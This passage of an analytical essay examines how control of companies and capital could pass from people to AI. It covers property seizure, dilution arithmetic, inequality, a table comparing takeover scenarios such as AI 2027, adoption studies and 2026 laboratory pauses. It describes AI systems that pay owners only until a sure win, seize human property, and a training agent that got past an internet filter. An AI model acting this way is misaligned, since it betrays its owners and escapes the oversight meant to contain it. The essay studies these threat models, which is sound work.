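None of this shows that the owners will be people. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists human ownership among Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions. Others are that people can make sound investment decisions when AI outthinks them, and that everyone respects property claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

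States have often taken property, and Trammell and Patel want them to take more through a steep, progressive tax on capital. They see this as almost the only way to limit inequality, but they expect owners to move their money to escape it. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. At a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes a year or less. Trammell and Patel warn that the country attracting the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Its investors would then depend on that one government not to take their wealth.

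Owners can also lose their property lawfully. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the laws so complex, and the kingdom's finances so full of loopholes, that other nobles lose their wealth by due process. If AI wrote the distributor's contracts, its shareholders could lose everything in lawful court cases.

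Assadi's argument depends on AIs expecting that if people's property is seized, AIs' property could be next. But governments have sometimes seized one group's property without endangering everyone else's. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took over the debts owed to them, and English law went on protecting other people's land. Zvi thinks AIs might agree to take people's property while respecting each other's. He also argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it even without a seizure, because the best investors will be AIs. If they aren't allowed to, he doubts the property system could keep working.

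Hanson's argument requires AIs and people to share a legal system, and in *AI 2027* they don't. In the slowdown ending, the American AI and its Chinese rival divide the resources of space between them according to their bargaining strength. They enforce the deal without courts, using chips that can run only a treaty-keeping AI, so they lose no protection when human courts stop working.

An AI manager with other aims may also have reason to keep paying the owners for a while. Consensus-1 prioritizes a certain win over a quick one, so it waits. A shareholder in 2029 would see the same rising share prices whether the AI meant to respect her property forever or only until the following summer. Years of reliable payments would therefore be weak evidence that Hanson was right.

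Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects human owners to lose their position even if they begin with all the capital, nobody uses force, and the rule of law survives. He uses the example of the landed aristocracy, as do Kulveit and colleagues. The aristocrats lived on rents, as Assadi and Hanson expect people to do, and the economy outgrew them.

### Dilution

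Owners can lose control in this way, called dilution, without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and companies with no human owner, like the one Bayern described, own the other 1%. Both earn the same return. People spend 3% of their wealth each year, while the ownerless companies reinvest everything. After t years, the human share of capital is

share = 99e^(−0.03t) / (99e^(−0.03t) + 1)

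The rate of return doesn't affect the ownership shares because it is the same for both groups. People still own about 96% after 50 years and 83% after 100, but only 20% after 200. Their share falls below half after about 153 years. This relative disempowerment happens legally, through the stock market. If capital earns 5% a year, people's wealth still grows by 2% a year and is about 55 times as large after 200 years.

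The result depends on how people spend and on how much the ownerless companies earn. If people instead spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 3% of their starting wealth, their spending would become a trivial fraction of their wealth as it grew. At a 5% return, the human share would then settle at about 97.5%. But if people spent 3% of their current wealth each year and the ownerless companies earned ten percentage points more, perhaps because they didn't have to wait for board decisions, the human share would fall below half after 35 years.

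A rule meant to reduce inequality could also dilute human ownership faster. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals, to stop the wealth of those who save most from outgrowing everyone else's. If all human owners spent 5% a year and the ownerless companies spent nothing, the human share would fall below half after 92 years instead of 153, so the rule would have to cover the companies too.

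Sudden loss is a much bigger danger than slow dilution in the first century. If there is a 1% chance each year that a state or an AI system takes everything, the chance that people still own anything after 100 years is only 37% (0.99^100). Even with a 0.2% annual risk, people's average loss over that century would be about as large as their loss from dilution. Dilution also leaves time to respond. A parliament that noticed it in year 60, when people still owned 94% of capital, could stop it by taxing ownerless companies at 3% of their assets a year, whereas nobody would be left to reverse a seizure like the one in *AI 2027*.

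But dilution could make a seizure easier. Zvi endorses an argument by Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people would lose their share of the capacity for violence along with their share of capital, and then lose control of the state. If so, the courts might stop protecting people's property long before year 153, while people still owned most of it on paper.

### Whose control it would be

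Even if shareholders keep all their rights, most people would control almost nothing because they own little capital. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house would gain little value from automation because it can't help make chips, robots or energy.

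Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income could reach 0.95 or more after full automation. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Small investors may also miss the fastest growth, because private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

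Hanson has criticised the inequality that would result if some people failed to insure themselves against a change like this. He suggested that politicians tax emulated workers and their copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable in a world that rich, and that the best reason to fear inequality is that wealth turns into power. But people without shares, wages or leverage over the government would receive the tax money only as charity.

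## How fast the handover goes and what drives it

Dilution would give a parliament decades to respond, whereas the laboratory in *AI 2027* outgrows its staff in under two years. The stories differ so much in speed partly because different forces move the company from one stage to the next.

### The stories side by side

Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) compares seven accounts of AI taking control, including Critch's production web and its fast version. It defines a takeover as AI systems making the most consequential decisions about the future while pursuing goals people would find undesirable. Three variables are enough to tell the accounts apart: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue.

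The software's goals also affect how strong competition has to be in a story. Software that tries to make the world look good to people causes few visible accidents until it can fool them, whereas software that simply maximises output, as in Critch's story, does obvious damage much earlier. Clarke and Martin point out that competition must then be strong enough to explain why companies keep using such software.

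Their framework works less well for companies. It uses "speed" to mean the speed of AI progress, but a firm might take ten years to adopt software that appeared overnight. It doesn't cover which jobs go first, and it treats competition as a secondary variable. Its definition of a takeover also excludes stories in which AI does nearly all the work but people stay in charge. The table below therefore compares how long a company takes to get from Stage 1 to Stage 4, and why.

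| Story | Time from Stage 1 to Stage 4 | Automated first | Main force | Must an AI want power? | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascended Economy* | Undated | Invention | Owners seeking profit | No | Owners who want income to spend |
| Critch's production web | Undated, perhaps a few years | Management or engineering | Competition between firms | No | Shared rules in the largest economies |
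| Critch's fast version | Skipped; the first firms have no staff | Dealmaking | Free copying of software | Only as a means to produce more | Keeping the software private |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Undated | Purchasing, then production schedules | Competition between firms, then states | No | Rules that other countries share |
| Cotton-Barratt's history | About 5 years for the first firms, over 10 for many | Routine tasks | Cost-cutting, then competition | No | Scarce robots and laws requiring human officers |
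| *AI 2027* | About 20 months to come close, in one laboratory | Coding | AI improving AI, and a race with China | Only for the takeover | Computing power, or the oversight committee |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Undated | No single function | Competition and cheap copying | No | International agreement |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Undated | Junior office work | Cost-cutting | No | Tools that help workers instead of replacing them |
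| Citrini's memo | Not reached by 2028 | Office work | Cost-cutting as sales fall | No | Government spending that replaces lost wages |
| *The Age of Em* | Skipped; copies replace people directly | Most jobs together | Cheap copying | No | Slow progress in brain scanning |
| BCG's AI-only firm | Skipped; founded at Stage 4 | Software, trading and marketing | Cost-cutting | No | Laws requiring human officers |
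| One-person company | Stays at Stage 2 | Office work | Cheap rented AI | No | Suppliers that cut off access |

In almost all of these stories, companies would stop needing their staff even if no AI sought power. In *AI 2027*, most OpenBrain employees can't usefully contribute by June 2027, before the misaligned Agent-4 exists. A laboratory that solved alignment would still have to decide what work its employees should do.

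### How the forces differ

Owners who want to cut costs would automate even without competitors. If the valve distributor were the only one in the country, replacing its human buyer with an AI agent would still raise its profit. But an owner who values her staff can ignore this incentive, and it weakens once there is little left to save.

Competition takes the choice away from her. A rival that has automated can cut its prices, and she must match them or lose customers. This pressure takes time to build because the rival has to automate successfully, pass on the savings and win over factories with existing contracts and habits.

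AI agents are easy to copy, which affects how quickly one firm's success spreads, though it isn't a motive for the handover. An agent that runs purchasing for one distributor could do the same for a thousand others within weeks. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies spend years getting inside OpenBrain and then copy Agent-2 in under two hours.

Using AI to improve AI directly affects only the few companies that build AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists it separately from the pressure on corporations to replace their staff with AI, and suggests that it could compress many decades of progress into a few months.

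Rivalry between states affects the pace through a few leaders, who can remove obstacles that would slow a company down. In *AI 2027*, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027 and 25% approve. Rival American companies, which would gain from a slowdown, lobby for rules to restrain OpenBrain. They fail because the President backs the company and his government fears losing to China. China is behind and would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

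States can also compete for revenue. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, countries that supply raw materials try harder to regulate automated firms. The firms leave or stop trading with them, and voters blame politicians for the lost jobs and taxes.

### Swapping the forces

If OpenBrain had the same rivals but its AI did not speed up its research, it would make eight months of normal progress in the eight months before September 2027. With the story's research multipliers, which reach 25 in August, overall progress runs at 2 times its normal speed from January, 2.5 times from March, 5.5 times from June and 13 times from August. If each figure holds until the next date, OpenBrain makes about 35 months of normal progress in those eight months.

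Without the feedback, reaching Agent-4 would take about three years. Competition could shorten that by leading investors to pay for more chips, but data centres take time to build. An American presidential election would fall within those three years. Safety researchers who found signs of misalignment would have months to investigate them between models.

In Cotton-Barratt's history, research is one of the slower uses of AI, and technology advances only 1.5 to 2 times as fast in the early 2030s as a decade earlier. Suppose the distributor takes 12 years to reach Stage 4: five waiting for better AI, four recording and redesigning its work, and three waiting for affordable robots. If feedback like OpenBrain's made AI improve ten times as fast, the five years would shrink to six months, but the whole change would still take seven and a half years.

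The feedback would also have to shorten the other seven years. AI might redesign the firm in a week, or design robots that factories could build quickly. A new distributor could also start with AI in every job and skip the redesign, as BCG's founders do. How long the old firm lasted would then depend on how quickly its customers switched.

If the handover takes ten years, people must have seen the problems and continued anyway, so the story needs a strong force driving the handover throughout. A story in which AI takes over within months doesn't need one, because people may have no time to react.

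### How fast firms are moving

Ordinary firms have so far moved at a pace closer to Cotton-Barratt's than OpenBrain's. On one question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in under three years if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month.

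Those firms may only be at Stage 1, since consulting a chatbot counts as using AI. Large companies have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey relies on what managers say about their own companies, and it counts small and large gains the same. Still, a manager who sees no extra profit has less reason to move to Stage 3.

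In software, AI can speed up one stage of a company's work much more than the stages that follow. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra coding may have improved the products, but people still had to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

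AI's measured abilities have grown much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though it later corrected an error that had raised recent models' results by up to a quarter. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

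In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the point where it could complete about half of tasks that take a person 16 hours. Getting to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, would require another 3.4 doublings. AI would get there around May 2027 if each doubling took four months, or in early 2028 at the older rate of seven months. METR's current tasks are too short to show which rate is right. Even then, AI would fail about half of the month-long tasks, so someone would still have to check which ones it had completed correctly.

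METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace suggests that AI laboratories are the exception among companies. The two swapped stories would lead us to expect this gap between laboratories and other firms, but it could narrow if agents become able to redesign a company by themselves.

### Do firms that automate outgrow the rest?

Critch's and Cotton-Barratt's stories both work only if companies that adopt AI slowly lose out to faster ones. Agents that can do a whole job are too new for long-term studies of the firms that use them, so the best evidence comes from older technology.

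*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) studied Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years compared with similar firms that didn't, and firms without robots lost many jobs. If that advantage repeated every four years, an adopter would need 12 to 15 years to reach twice the output of a rival that started at the same size. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots. The economists adjusted for this, but they may still have credited robots with some growth that had another cause.

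In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Those firms became more productive and hired more people, but their competitors shrank and total industry employment fell. This is the competitive pressure Critch describes, although it acted over years and every firm still had human managers.

The evidence on AI itself is more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job advertisements and workers' résumés to estimate how much American firms invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested substantially more than average (by one standard deviation) had about 20% more sales growth over the period. They grew by developing new products and took on more staff, and their sales per worker did not clearly rise. So their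 growth did not move them towards Stage 4.

All three studies compare firms that chose to automate with firms that chose not to. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) instead assigned AI at random. They gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the two groups' average performance did not differ. With the AI adviser, entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial gained 15% or more, while those who had been doing badly lost close to 10%. If larger firms respond the same way, AI could widen the gap between good and bad managers instead of simply rewarding whoever adopts it first. The trial tested advice at Stage 1, so it can't show what happens when AI takes over management.

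None of these studies shows that firms went bankrupt because they refused AI, but firms may act as if this were settled. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, applies the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Similarly, if every distributor believes that slow adopters die, they may all automate quickly and cut their prices, and any slow ones would then be in real trouble. Investors can add to the pressure, as when Block's shares jumped after it dismissed nearly half its staff.

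### Companies that stopped

In 2026 several AI companies chose to go slower than they could have. Besides its two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

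OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. It announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in any use of them with software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

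The pauses count against the strongest version of the competition argument, in which competition keeps any company from stopping. But each pause followed an accident or a failed test, and the ones that ended had lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses did not show whether a laboratory would accept falling behind a rival for a year. The pattern looks more like Christiano's story, in which people sensibly fix each failure and carry on.

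The companies' promises also depend on their rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators delay a company much less than a deliberate slowdown would, and neither company offered to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety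 and security concerns. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

*TASRA* uses the example of lead in food to argue for binding rules. A small amount of lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but lead in everyone's food for years can damage a whole population's mental health. Diners can't detect this, so a regulator tests the food. Critch and Russell want similar regulation for algorithms, because a step that is harmless at one company could be dangerous when thousands take it. They warn that if only some places adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may run in the places that don't.

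Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects more resistance than most of these stories include. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that could slow or reverse the process. The criticism applies less to *TASRA*, which can end in war between people and companies. In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026, but this has almost no effect on OpenBrain's pace.

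He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. His historical examples illustrate how this might happen but don't show how likely it is. But workers have a reason to act early. If the distributor's drivers expect robots to replace them in three years, a strike will be far more effective now, while the valves still can't leave the warehouse without them.
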